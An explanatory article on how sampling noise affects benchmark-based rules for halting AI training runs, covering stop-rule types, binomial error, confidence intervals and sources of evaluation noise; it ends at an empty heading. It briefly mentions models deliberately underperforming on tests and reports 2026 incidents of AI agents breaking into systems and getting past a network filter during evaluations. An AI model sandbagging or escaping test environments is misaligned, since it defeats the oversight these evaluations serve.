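# Statistical power and noise in benchmark-based rules for stopping a training run

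## What a benchmark-based stop rule is and how it can go wrong

Developers train a large language model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, over many small steps. A big run can take months and occupy thousands of chips. The training software periodically saves the current weights to disk as a checkpoint. Each checkpoint is a working model, so engineers can load it, ask it questions and mark the answers. They usually do this with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known right answers, so that they can compare checkpoints.

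A benchmark-based stop rule is a written commitment, made before training begins, to halt or pause the run if one of those scores crosses a stated threshold. The rule may be meant to catch the model losing an ability it should keep or gaining a dangerous one. The developer sets the rule in advance because, once the scores are known, people may have a reason to explain a bad one away.

A stop rule can go wrong because the benchmark score is only an estimate. A benchmark contains n questions from a much larger population that could have tested the same ability. A checkpoint's true accuracy, p, is the share of that whole population it would answer correctly. Engineers can't observe p, so they rely on the measured accuracy, which is the share of the n questions the checkpoint answered correctly in one run. The two will differ somewhat by chance, and when p is close to the threshold, even a small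 difference can put the score on the wrong side.

Suppose a model's true accuracy stays at 80% for the whole run. Its developer wants to preserve that ability and has decided in advance to stop the run if measured accuracy falls below 77%. Because the model's true accuracy never drops, any stop triggered by this rule would be a mistake.

### The parts of a stop rule

To write such a rule, a developer has to choose a score, a threshold, a schedule and a consequence.

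A stop rule needs to specify how the benchmark score is measured. The same checkpoint can score quite differently depending on how the questions are worded, whether it refuses some of them, and whether it answers each one once or many times with only the most common answer counted. If the rule specifies only "accuracy on benchmark X", people may disagree about whether it has been triggered.

The threshold is a number on the same scale as the score. A developer who is very worried about stopping too late can set it well short of the level at which harm begins and accept some unnecessary stops.

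The schedule sets how often someone runs the benchmark. Each evaluation of a checkpoint against the rule is a look, and K is the number of looks in a run. In a short forum post, *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, Hillebrandt (2023) proposed that developers test more often as a run consumes more computing power, and that the run stop automatically if the tests show a sudden jump in ability. Frequent looks make it possible to detect a real change sooner, but each look is also another opportunity for a fluke, so Hillebrandt suggested a randomisation method to correct for the repeated testing.

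Finally, the rule must specify what happens when the score crosses the threshold. The software can end the job immediately, or a manager can pause it until a second evaluation comes back. The crossing may also only trigger a slower, more expensive round of testing that decides whether the run continues. A fluke crossing is equally likely under all these arrangements, but its consequences vary enormously.

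### Four kinds of rule

A *floor rule*, such as the 77% rule above, stops a run when a benchmark score falls below a fixed number. A developer might use one to guard against a model getting worse at arithmetic while it is trained on legal documents, or refusing fewer harmful requests while it is trained to be more helpful.

Industry practice includes at least a weaker measure similar to the floor rule. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on methods used by the large developers that belong to this industry body, notes that unexpectedly low scores during training may call for more thorough testing, a much milder response than halting the run. The concern is with the measurement, since a low score may mean that the evaluation is broken or that the model is deliberately underperforming.

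A *ceiling rule* is triggered when a score rises above a fixed number. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* contains an example. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and it wrote the framework as a template for developers whose models are still well behind the leaders. The template lists benchmarks of general ability, such as MMLU (broad knowledge) and HumanEval (programming), with a blank beside each for a score that the model must stay under. Another list covers abilities of concern, such as laboratory protocols in biology and finding vulnerabilities in software. METR supplies reference scores to help developers fill in the blanks. On ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, human experts scored 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview model 73.1% and its older GPT-4o 57.4%. Each model answered every question 32 times, and its consensus answer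 was scored.

METR recommends setting the scores conservatively, significantly below those of the human experts and the reference models, because simple benchmarks are only a rough proxy for risky abilities. Reaching any one score on the lists ends the light regime. If a developer lists eight benchmarks, random noise on any of the eight could therefore end it whenever the model is tested.

In METR's template, when a benchmark score crosses the threshold, a named person or team notifies the chief executive and an outside auditor, and stricter measures take effect, beginning with intensive evaluations. Separate clauses cover halting. Development may continue only as far as an approved safety case allows. A safety case is a written argument, here reviewed by a committee and a third party, that the next stretch of training will not reach a hazardous ability without safeguards in place. Development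 also stops if the developer cannot confirm within four weeks of starting the evaluations that its security matches the model's abilities. A score that crosses the threshold by chance therefore triggers a round of intensive testing rather than an immediate halt.

The remaining two kinds have no fixed threshold and come from an older practice called early stopping. A neural network trained for too long on the same examples starts to overfit, meaning that it memorises them and its error on new examples rises again. To detect this, engineers hold back some data as a validation set and track the network's error on it. Prechelt's *Early Stopping* describes the textbook method, which is to check the validation error every few epochs (passes through the training data), stop as soon as it is higher than at the previous check, and keep the weights from that previous check.

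On real data, stopping at the first rise in validation error ends training far too soon. Prechelt showed the validation curve of a small network learning to classify types of glass. The first rise was temporary, and the curve had 16 local minima before severe overfitting began at about epoch 400, with the lowest at epoch 205. However, training to epoch 400 instead of stopping soon after the first deep dip at epoch 45 took about seven times as long and improved the validation error by only 1.1%.

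One of Prechelt's remedies is a *drop rule*, which fires when performance has worsened by more than a set amount from a measured baseline. His baseline is the best result so far. If E(t) is the validation error after epoch t, and E_opt(t) the lowest error recorded up to then, the loss relative to the best is

GL(t) = 100 × (E(t) / E_opt(t) − 1)

and training stops once GL exceeds a chosen percentage. With a best error of 9.5 and a current one of 9.7, GL is about 2.1, so a rule set at 2% would fire and one set at 3% would not.

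Noise affects the baseline of a drop rule, a weakness that a floor rule lacks. Suppose the developer in the running example had written "stop if accuracy falls more than three points below the first measurement". If the first measurement is exactly 80%, this is the same as the 77% rule. If it happens to be 82%, the threshold is 79%, one point below the true accuracy of 80%. Using the best result so far as the baseline makes this worse, because the best of many noisy results is likely to overestimate the true accuracy.

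Some large developers are interested in rules of this kind. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they are exploring whether they can evaluate one checkpoint thoroughly and then use automatic metrics to confirm that later versions stay within acceptable bounds of it. The Forum says these techniques are not yet reliable. Many developers may also apply the same idea to increases, by setting in advance how large a gain over an earlier model triggers a fuller assessment.

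A *patience rule* stops training after a set number of unfavorable evaluations, regardless of the size of the change. Prechelt's version stops when the validation error has risen from one check to the next s times in a row. Current services mostly count evaluations that fail to beat the best result so far. Together AI, which rents out computing for model training, documents an example with patience set to 2. The best validation loss (a measure of error) came at step 48, the next two evaluations did not improve on it, and the job stopped at step 72 of a planned 120. The service then returned the checkpoint from step 48 as the final model.

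These two ways of counting can disagree. If the losses at three successive evaluations are 1.00, 1.10 and 1.05, a rule with a patience of 2 stops training because neither later loss is below 1.00. Prechelt's version with s = 2 continues because the loss fell at the last evaluation.

Prechelt also measured the effect of waiting longer before stopping, by recording when each of 14 stopping criteria would have ended training in 1,296 runs on 12 problems. In about 59% of runs, stopping after two successive rises in validation error found the lowest error that any of the criteria reached. Waiting for eight rises increased that to about 76%, but training took roughly four times as long on average. The networks were tiny by present standards, so the percentages will not carry over to a language model. The pattern is still instructive, because it shows that a rule that waits for fewer rises saves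 time but often stops training at a temporary rise in error.

Using a patience rule as a floor or ceiling would be a mistake, because it fires when the model stops improving. If a model holds steady at 80%, a patience rule would fire even though a floor rule would not.

### How common such rules are

Early stopping is routine, but rules that halt the training of a leading model because a benchmark score crossed a published threshold seem to be rare. The Frontier Model Forum describes an arrangement in which benchmarks serve as leading indicators during training. A jump in scores prompts investigation and fuller tests, and people with designated authority decide whether training continues. Developers may start with a subset of a large benchmark and run the full benchmark only if the early score approaches the level of concern.

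Company policies tend to define their thresholds in terms other than benchmark scores. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, for instance, sets its thresholds for weaponisation by how much a model would help someone carry out a catastrophic threat scenario. A benchmark can provide evidence of this, but no single score is enough to establish it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an assessment of developers' safety practices, recommended that Google DeepMind make its thresholds measurable and reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments".

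Magic, a start-up that trains coding models, plans to update its AGI Readiness Policy. According to a footnote in Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the new version will cover conditions for deployment and safety requirements during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. The footnote does not mention benchmarks or scores, so it is unclear whether the new policy will include a stop rule.

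Firmer rules have been proposed. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a forum post, suggests halting once models reach a two-month time horizon on METR's measure, meaning they succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months. The reasoning is that a good researcher needs about two months to produce a paper that a leading machine-learning conference will accept. The post acknowledges that the figure is somewhat arbitrary.

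The training pauses that laboratories announced in 2026 had other causes. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, a month after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Path to Astra*, a post OpenAI published in September, also described this pause. In late September OpenAI again paused work on its most capable models. The Press Trust of India, citing the company's report, said the trigger was an agent that had got past a network filter. Anthropic's August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments, after the company had disclosed break-ins by its own models during misconfigured tests.

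One episode came closer to a threshold rule. Reuters reported in August that OpenAI could not rule out a "critical" level of ability in its unreleased Astra model and had paused internal work on it that did not meet stronger controls. But being unable to rule out a level of ability is a fairly cautious judgement, which is different from a score crossing a threshold.

### Two ways to be wrong

At each look, a stop rule either stops the run or lets it continue, and the true accuracy is either above or below the threshold, so there are four possible outcomes.

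| | The rule fires | The rule stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **True accuracy is on the acceptable side** | False stop | Training rightly continues |
| **True accuracy has crossed the threshold** | Training rightly stops | Missed stop |

In the running example, a false stop occurs when the model's true accuracy is still 80% but a look returns 76%. A missed stop occurs when true accuracy has fallen below 77% but a look returns 78%. If true accuracy falls from 80% to 78%, the model has gotten worse but is still above the threshold, so a stop would count as false. A developer who considers a two-point loss unacceptable would need a higher threshold.

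Both errors concern accuracy on the benchmark's population of questions, and neither covers the possibility that the benchmark tests the wrong thing. The Frontier Model Forum warns that benchmarks often connect only indirectly to real-world risk, and that a low score may reflect refusals or deliberate underperformance. Enlarging the benchmark does not solve these problems, since a model that deliberately underperforms on a hundred questions will also do so on ten thousand.

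Under a floor rule, a false stop leaves expensive chips idle while engineers look for a fault that does not exist. They may also return to an earlier checkpoint and throw away good training. If false stops happen often, engineers will learn to override the rule, and it will no longer protect the run. A missed stop also wastes computing time, because a damaged model goes on training. Once someone notices, though, the team can often recover by returning to a checkpoint from before the decline, if it kept one. In ordinary early stopping, a false stop does even less harm. Together AI, for example, keeps the best checkpoint and refunds unused steps.

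Under a ceiling rule, errors in the score have the opposite effects. An unlucky set of questions that lowers the score can hide a dangerous ability, whereas under a floor rule it would trigger a needless stop. The two errors also differ more in the harm they do. A false stop delays the model and may give an advantage to competitors who did not stop. After a missed stop, developers keep training, and perhaps release, a model with an ability for which they have prepared no safeguards. Going back to an old checkpoint does not help if someone has already stolen the weights or used the model to do harm. The Frontier Model Forum points out that some of this danger exists before any release, because a model with autonomous abilities might take unexpected actions even in a controlled setting.

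The same report says that developers may prefer to send too many models for further assessment, since missing a harmful ability has more serious consequences than running extra tests. This reasoning is persuasive when a false alarm leads only to extra tests, but less clearly so when it shuts down a run worth many millions of dollars. A developer who tolerates false alarms as readily in the second case may soon find the rule too expensive to follow.

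## How sampling error carries a score across a threshold

The model in the running example has a true accuracy of 80%, so on a benchmark of 200 questions it gets 160 right on average. At any one look, it has only about a 7% chance of getting exactly 160. The number varies with which questions are drawn, and if it drops to 153 or lower, measured accuracy is below 77% and the run stops. The chance of stopping through bad luck depends on how widely the number of correct answers spreads around 160.

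### From single answers to the standard error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, bases his formulas for the error in a score on this random draw of questions. Take a single draw and give the model 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its average mark is p. The variance is the average squared distance from that mean. A right answer lies 1 − p above the mean and has probability p, while a wrong answer lies p below it and has probability 1 − p, so

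variance of one answer = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Now let the benchmark contain n questions, and assume that they are independent, meaning that success on one tells you nothing about success on another once you know p. (Questions about the same passage of text break this assumption, and the next section deals with them.) The variances of independent answers add up. The number correct, X, therefore has mean np and variance np(1 − p), and the chance of any particular count k is

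P(X = k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the n questions the model gets right. This is the binomial distribution. With 200 questions and p = 80%, the mean is 160 and the variance is 32, and the square root of 32 gives a typical distance from the mean of 5.7 questions.

Dividing by n turns the count into measured accuracy, and the typical distance into the standard error:

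standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 200 questions at 80%, this is 2.8 percentage points, nearly as large as the three-point gap between the model and its threshold.

The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 50%, so a model that gets half the questions right has the noisiest score. On 200 questions, the standard error is 3.5 points for that model, 1.5 points for a model at 95%, and 0.7 points for one at 99%.

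Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions, because the error falls with the square root of their number, and adding questions can be expensive. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the example of CUAD, a set of 510 contracts that law students and attorneys labelled at an estimated cost of about $2 million. At the same price per contract, a set four times the size would cost about $6 million more. They argue that small benchmarks are becoming more common because of such costs, and cite MLE-bench, with 75 machine-learning competitions, and the AIME mathematics contest, with 15 problems. At a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error would be 4.6 points on 75 questions and 10.3 points on 15.

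### The chance of crossing at a single look

What decides a single look is the distance from true accuracy to the threshold, counted in standard errors. If t is the threshold, that distance is

z = (p − t) / standard error

The three-point gap in the running example is 1.06 standard errors with 200 questions, so a score can easily cross it by chance. With 1,000 questions, the gap is 2.37 standard errors.

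The chance of a false stop depends on the model's true accuracy, p, as well as the gap between p and the floor, because the standard error depends on p. With 200 questions, a true accuracy of 95% and a floor of 92%, the three-point gap is 1.95 standard errors, and the chance of a false stop at one look is 2.4%. With a true accuracy of 80% and a floor of 77%, the gap is the same but the chance is 12.6%.

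To find the per-look false-stop probability, a, exactly, add up the binomial chances of every count that would trigger the rule:

a = P(X = 0) + P(X = 1) + … + P(X = m)

where m is the largest whole number below n × t. For 200 questions, n × t is 154, so m is 153. Any statistics package will do this sum in an instant.

The usual shortcut is to replace the binomial with a normal (bell-shaped) curve that has the same mean and spread. This works for large n because, by the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results is nearly normally distributed. The chance of a false stop is then roughly the area under the curve more than z standard errors below the mean.

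The continuity correction accounts for the number of correct answers always being a whole number. In a bar chart of the binomial, the bar for 153 correct answers runs from 152.5 to 153.5, so the area should extend to 153.5. The distance from the mean becomes (160 − 153.5)/5.66, or 1.15 standard errors, and the estimate falls from 14.4% to 12.5%.

The table gives the exact chance and both approximations for the running example.

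| Questions (n) | Standard error | Gap in standard errors | Stops at or below | Exact a | Normal, uncorrected | Normal, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 points | 0.53 | 38 correct | 28.9% | 29.8% | 29.8% |
| 200 | 2.8 points | 1.06 | 153 correct | 12.6% | 14.4% | 12.5% |
| 500 | 1.8 points | 1.68 | 384 correct | 4.3% | 4.7% | 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 2.37 | 769 correct | 0.88% | 0.89% | 0.79% |

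The rule would stop a healthy run at more than one look in four with 50 questions, and at fewer than one in a hundred with 1,000. The chance of a wrong stop falls by larger factors as n grows, because the tail of the distribution thins out quickly. Going from 50 questions to 200 cuts the chance by a little more than half, while going from 200 to 1,000 divides it by 14. These figures are for one look, and the chance over a whole run with many looks is higher.

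The same figures apply in reverse to a ceiling rule. If a model's true accuracy on dangerous tasks is 20% and the rule stops the run at any score above 23%, the chance of a false stop with 200 questions is again 12.6%.

Both approximations are good enough for a rough plan, but they are less reliable far out in the tail because the binomial distribution is lopsided at 80%. A model expected to answer 160 of 200 questions correctly can score at most 40 above that but up to 160 below it, so very low scores are a little more common than the normal curve implies. With 1,000 questions, the corrected estimate is about a tenth too low, and the uncorrected one is closer only because its two errors happen to cancel. A developer who wants a false-stop probability of one in a thousand or less should use the exact sum.

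### Thresholds that fall between whole questions

A score on 50 questions can only be a multiple of two percentage points. The 77% threshold corresponds to 38.5 correct answers, so the rule fires at 38 correct answers or fewer (76%) but not at 39 (78%). Any threshold above 76% and up to 78% gives the same rule. Raising the threshold to 78.5% makes the rule also fire at 39, which increases the chance of a false stop from 28.9% to 41.6%. Lowering it to 75.5% reduces the chance to 18.6%, and no threshold gives a chance between 18.6% and 28.9%, such as 25%.

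Adding questions to the benchmark lowers the false-stop probability on average, but because of the steps, adding one or two can raise it. If the developer leaves the threshold at 77%, it takes 12 wrong answers to stop the run with 50, 51 or 52 questions. Going from 50 to 52 questions therefore only gives the model more chances to make a twelfth mistake, and the false-stop probability climbs from 28.9% to 34.1%. At 53 questions it takes 13 wrong answers, and the probability drops to 25.1%.

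The wording of the threshold can also matter. On 200 questions, 154 correct answers is exactly 77%, which stops the run if the rule is "at 77% or below" but not if it is "below 77%". Including that score raises the false-stop probability from 12.6% to 16.5%. With 50 questions the two rules are equivalent, because no score can be exactly 77%. A developer can avoid the problem by writing the threshold as a count ("stop at 153 or fewer correct out of 200").

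### Working back from a score to the true accuracy

The calculation so far starts from a known true accuracy and gives the chance of a low score. But after a look at the benchmark, the engineers have the score and want to estimate the true accuracy.

With 50 questions, the 28.9% in the table is the chance that a healthy model triggers the rule. People often confuse this with the chance that a given stop was false, which also depends on what share of the checkpoints are healthy. Suppose the rule is checked 100 times, 90 times on healthy checkpoints with a true accuracy of 80% and 10 times on damaged ones with a true accuracy of 74%. About 26 of the healthy checkpoints would trigger the rule, as would about 7 of the damaged ones, since each damaged checkpoint has a 68% chance of scoring 38 or lower. Nearly four in five of those 33 stops would be false. If half the checkpoints were damaged,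 the same benchmark and rule would produce about 30% false stops.

Developers rarely know what share of their checkpoints is damaged, but they can compute a confidence interval without knowing it. The interval is a range of true accuracies reasonably compatible with the score. A 95% interval comes from a method that should capture the true accuracy in 95% of repetitions. The method's coverage is the share of repetitions in which it actually does.

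The textbook method starts from the standard error. But the formula for the standard error contains p, which is now the unknown. In the table this caused no trouble, because p was 80% by assumption. The usual solution, and the one in Miller, is to put measured accuracy in its place:

measured accuracy ± 1.96 × √(measured accuracy × (1 − measured accuracy)/n)

Statisticians call this the Wald interval. Its weakness is that luck affects both the score and its apparent precision. Suppose the 80% model gets lucky and answers 45 out of 50 correctly. The formula gives 90% plus or minus 8.3 points, or 81.7% to 98.3%, which excludes the true 80%. If the model is equally unlucky and gets 35 right, the formula gives 70% plus or minus 12.7 points, which includes 80%. Both scores are 10 points from the true value, but the interval around the higher one is much narrower.

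The problem is worse near the ends of the scale. If a model gets every question right or every question wrong, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point. If the score is just short of either extreme, the interval extends below 0% or above 100%. With 50 questions, for example, 47 correct answers give an upper limit above 100%. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in results from real models on a 20-question test of tool use.

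For a ceiling rule on a dangerous ability, scores near zero are normal for most of the run. Failing all 30 tasks in a hazardous set does not prove that a model's chance of success is zero. Chang (2026), in *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression*, makes this point about any unbroken series of failures, and for right-or-wrong data uses an estimate that adds half a success and half a failure to the counts. For 30 failures, this estimate is 1.6% instead of zero.

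Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed by exact calculation that the Wald interval can fail even when the true proportion is not extreme and the sample is not tiny. For a true proportion of 20% (or, by symmetry, 80%), the coverage of the 95% interval is 94.6% with 30 observations but only 92.8% with 98. With 100 observations, it is 95.2% when the true proportion is 10.6% and 91.1% when it is 10.7%. These jumps come from the same whole-number steps that affect the threshold. Brown and colleagues also found that the usual textbook rules, which allow the method once the expected numbers of successes and failures both reach 5 or 10, do not guarantee good coverage.

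They attribute the errors to these steps and to the skew of the binomial. The steps matter more in a two-sided interval, but the skew can matter more in a one-sided one. Stop rules are one-sided, because a floor rule applies only to low scores and a ceiling rule only to high ones. A developer therefore can't assume that a 95% interval misses equally often on each side.

### Intervals for small benchmarks

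The Wilson interval, from 1927, still relies on the normal curve but does not substitute the score for the truth. For each possible true accuracy p, it uses the standard error that p itself would produce, and keeps p if the score is within 1.96 of those standard errors. The limits are the two values of p that satisfy

(measured accuracy − p)² = z² × p(1 − p)/n

with z = 1.96 for 95%. This is a quadratic equation. Writing m for measured accuracy, its solutions are

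(m + z²/2n ± z × √(m(1 − m)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Suppose a look in the running example triggers the rule with 38 correct out of 50, so m = 0.76. Then z²/2n is 0.038 and 1 + z²/n is 1.077, which puts the centre of the interval at (0.76 + 0.038)/1.077, or 74.1%. The square root is 0.0635. Multiplying it by 1.96 and dividing by 1.077 gives 11.6 points on either side, so the interval runs from 62.6% to 85.7%. It contains both the 77% threshold and the healthy value of 80%, so a stop based on 50 questions is weak evidence that anything is wrong.

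The interval's centre has moved from 76% toward 50%, which keeps the interval within the scale and stops it from shrinking to a single point when the score is 0% or 100%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution instead of the normal curve. Its lower limit is the true accuracy at which a score of 38 or higher has a 2.5% chance, and its upper limit is the true accuracy at which a score of 38 or lower has that same chance. Its coverage is never below 95%, and in practice it is often well above that because the interval is wider than necessary. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative".

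A third approach is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, a distribution that expresses what someone believes about p before seeing the score, and updates it with the data. If the prior makes every true accuracy from 0% to 100% equally likely, then after s right answers and f wrong ones the updated distribution, or posterior, is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + f. For 38 right answers out of 50, the posterior is Beta(39, 13), and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

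The engineers want to know whether true accuracy has fallen below 77%. Under the Beta(39, 13) posterior, the chance that it has is about 61%. This figure depends on the flat prior, and a developer whose last ten checkpoints all scored around 80% has reason to think a sudden fall less likely than that prior implies.

| Method | 38 right out of 50 | 0 right out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald (measured score in the formula) | 64.2% to 87.8% | 0% to 0% |
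| Wilson | 62.6% to 85.7% | 0% to 11.4% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 61.8% to 86.9% | 0% to 11.6% |
| Beta posterior, flat prior | 62.5% to 85.7% | 0.1% to 11.2% |

The three alternatives differ from one another by about a point at most, but they differ more from the Wald interval, especially for a high score on a small sample. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a score of 88% on 30 cases, for which the Wald interval is 76.3% to 99.6% and the Wilson interval is 71.9% to 95.5%.

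For samples of up to 40, Brown and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or the Beta posterior with a slightly different prior. For larger samples they prefer a simpler method, which for a 95% interval amounts to adding two right and two wrong answers to the results and then using the Wald formula.

### How much the normal approximation matters

Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods by simulation, where the true accuracy is known. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%. For each one, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four benchmark sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 simulated evaluations. They built intervals with every method and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true accuracy. They ran the experiment five times, and the results barely varied.

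At 100 questions, nominal 95% Wald intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 1.5 times as often as they should. Coverage was lower for smaller benchmarks and for the bootstrap, a popular method that estimates error by resampling the observed answers many times. The Wilson and Beta-posterior intervals stayed close to 95% coverage throughout.

Bowyer and colleagues also ran 3,000 simulations with the true accuracy fixed at 80% and saw much the same pattern as in the average over all true accuracies from 0% to 100%. That average alone could exaggerate the problem for a model at 80%, because it includes the extremes, where the Wald interval is at its worst. The exact figure of 92.8% from Brown and colleagues, for 98 observations at an equivalent proportion, agrees with the simulations at 80%.

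Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, reached similar conclusions from separate simulations of evaluations with fewer than 100 items. He recommends the Wilson interval for a single right-or-wrong score and advises strongly against the bootstrap at these sizes. He also found that Bowyer and colleagues' proposed method for comparing two models on the same questions deteriorated beyond about 125 questions. This matters for a drop rule, where engineers compare a checkpoint with an earlier one.

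This conflicts with Miller less than the title of the Bowyer paper suggests. Miller recommends computing standard errors from the central limit theorem, and his examples include HumanEval, which has 164 questions, but his argument is for evaluations with a large number of questions. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation works well with thousands. They decline to name a size at which it becomes safe, because that depends too much on the context. They argue that the alternatives are just as easy to compute and do no worse on large benchmarks, so nobody needs to know that size. This is persuasive for a single right-or-wrong score, for which SciPy, a standard Python library, computes the Wilson interval in one line.

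Wald and Wilson intervals are often similar. A model that answers 137 of HumanEval's 164 questions correctly has a Wald interval of 77.9% to 89.2% and a Wilson interval of 77.1% to 88.4%. With 760 correct out of 1,000, the endpoints differ by about a tenth of a percentage point.

The dispute does not affect the false-stop probability for a floor rule with a fixed threshold, because calculating that probability requires no interval. The developer chooses a true accuracy and puts it into the exact binomial sum.

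The choice of method matters when the rule refers to an interval, particularly for a dangerous ability that the model rarely shows. Suppose a developer will continue training only while the upper end of the 95% interval for success on hazardous tasks stays under 10%. The model tries 30 tasks and succeeds at one. Training continues if the developer uses the Wald interval, which ends at 9.8%, but stops under the Wilson interval, which ends at 16.7%. The Wilson interval would stop training even if the model had failed every task, because its upper limit for 0 out of 30 is 11.4%, while the Wald limit is zero. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of how often chatbots intervene to protect someone, uses Wilson intervals because many of its results were close to 0% or 100%, and it reports the same 16.7% upper limit for one case in 30.

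## Which noise counts: questions, answers and checkpoints

Two models can have the same true accuracy of 80% for different reasons. Suppose the first has an 80% chance of getting any question right each time it is asked, while the second always gets the same 80% of all possible questions right and always fails the rest. On 200 freshly drawn questions with one answer each, their scores follow the same distribution, with a standard error of 2.8 points and a 12.6% chance of a false stop. But if engineers ask the same 200 questions again, the first model's score will probably change by a few points, while the second's will stay the same.

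The first model's score contains only answer noise, and the second's contains only question noise. Real models' scores contain both. A developer needs to know how much of each there is, because asking every question several times reduces answer noise but not question noise.

### Splitting the variance

Let x be the model's chance of answering a particular question correctly. It is high for easy questions and low for hard ones, and its average over all questions is the true accuracy, p. One right-or-wrong answer to that question has variance x(1 − x). The law of total variance then splits the variance of an answer to a randomly drawn question into two parts:

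p(1 − p) = Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)]

The question noise, Var(x), measures how much x differs from question to question. The answer noise, E[x(1 − x)], is the average of x(1 − x) over all questions. Miller introduced this split for language model evaluations, and Wang (2025) measured both parts on real models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calling them data noise and prediction noise. Their total is fixed for a given true accuracy, so if two models have the same true accuracy, the one with more question noise has less answer noise.

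Miller works through a case in which x is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The average of x is 1/2 and the average of x² is 1/3, so

question noise = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12

answer noise = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6

Together they make 1/4, which is p(1 − p) at 50%. Two-thirds of the variance comes from the answers.

Now let the model answer each question r times, and average. The variance of the whole score becomes

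(Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)]/r)/n

In Miller's case, two answers per question cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and six by five-ninths. No number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the 1/12 from the questions remains. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it can fall by 42% at most.

The running example requires a spread of per-question accuracy that averages 80%. Wang found that a Beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p fits real models well. Under this distribution, the model gets most questions nearly always right or nearly always wrong, and question noise and answer noise are equal, at 0.08 each. With 200 questions, ten answers per question would lower the standard error from 2.8 to 2.1 points, and the chance of a false stop at one look from 12.6% to about 8%. Unlimited answers would lower that chance only to about 7%.

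Ten answers to one hard question are likely to be wrong together, so the 2,000 answers are not independent. Treating them as independent in the simple formula would give a standard error of 0.9 points, less than half the correct figure.

On multiple-choice tests where the model answers immediately, with no written reasoning, engineers can remove the answer noise without repeating any questions. They can score each question by the probability the model assigns to the correct option, which equals the average score it would get over an unlimited number of answers.

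### Questions that come in groups

Results on different questions can also be correlated. In DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, many questions concern the same passage, so a model that misreads the passage may get several wrong. Similarly, MGSM contains the same school mathematics problems in many languages. The basic formula assumes that questions are independent, so it underestimates the standard error on both benchmarks.

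Miller's correction adds the products of the deviations for every pair of questions in the same group. If every group has m questions and scores within a group have correlation ρ, the correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Suppose the 200 questions in the running example came from 20 passages with ten questions each, and the correlation was 0.2. The variance would be 2.8 times as large, the standard error would be 4.7 points, and the chance of a false stop would be about 25%.

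Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the simple one on DROP, 1.88 times on MGSM and 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test. On DROP, about a ninth as many independent questions would have given the same precision. A developer who judges a benchmark's precision by its number of questions could therefore be badly wrong.

### Why a lower temperature is no cure

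Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to remove answer noise. The temperature controls how randomly the model picks each next word, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. His argument follows from the split above.

On a true-or-false test where x is again uniform from 0 to 1, setting the temperature to zero makes every question with x above one-half a certain success and every question below it a certain failure. The answer noise disappears, but the question noise triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total for a single answer is the same as before, but averaging repeated answers to the same questions can no longer reduce it. Wang observed this shift on CRUXEval, a test of whether models can work out what short programs do. Answer noise was larger than question noise at a temperature of 0.8 but smaller at 0.2, while the total barely changed.

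Lowering the temperature can also change the expected score. If x is uniform from 1/3 to 1, the expected score is 66.7% at normal temperature but 75% at temperature zero. The question noise also becomes about five times as large. A threshold chosen from scores at one temperature may therefore be wrong at another.

Answers are not fully repeatable even at temperature zero. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the same 200 mathematics problems twice at that setting. On 7.5% of the problems, the model was right one time and wrong the other. Two repeats of the experiment gave 8.0% and 4.5%. The main cause was batching, in which a server processes many requests together. When the researchers sent requests one at a time, 2% of the answers still changed between right and wrong.

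### These questions, or the ability they sample

A rule to stop training if accuracy on a set of 200 questions falls below 77% can be read narrowly, as concerning only those questions, or broadly, as concerning the ability they test, in which case the questions are only a sample.

Suppose the 200 questions are slightly hard, so that a model with a true accuracy of 80% scores 78% on them on average. On the narrow reading, which concerns only these 200 questions, 78% is the correct figure and only answer noise can cause a mistake. On the broad reading, which concerns the wider set of questions they were drawn from, the benchmark is two points too low. Rerunning it will not reveal this error, which recurs at every look, so the errors at different looks are correlated.

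Wang gives two examples where the narrow reading is right. One is a driving theory test whose questions are public, so learning those questions is the whole task. The other is a set of important open problems, where a solution is valuable in itself. He argues that in most other cases people care about the underlying ability, so they have to count both kinds of noise.

I think most stop rules belong with those other cases. A developer who worries that a model is forgetting arithmetic is worried about all arithmetic, and one who fears that it is learning to break into computers is worried about computers outside the test too.

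### A 50% threshold on 45 tasks

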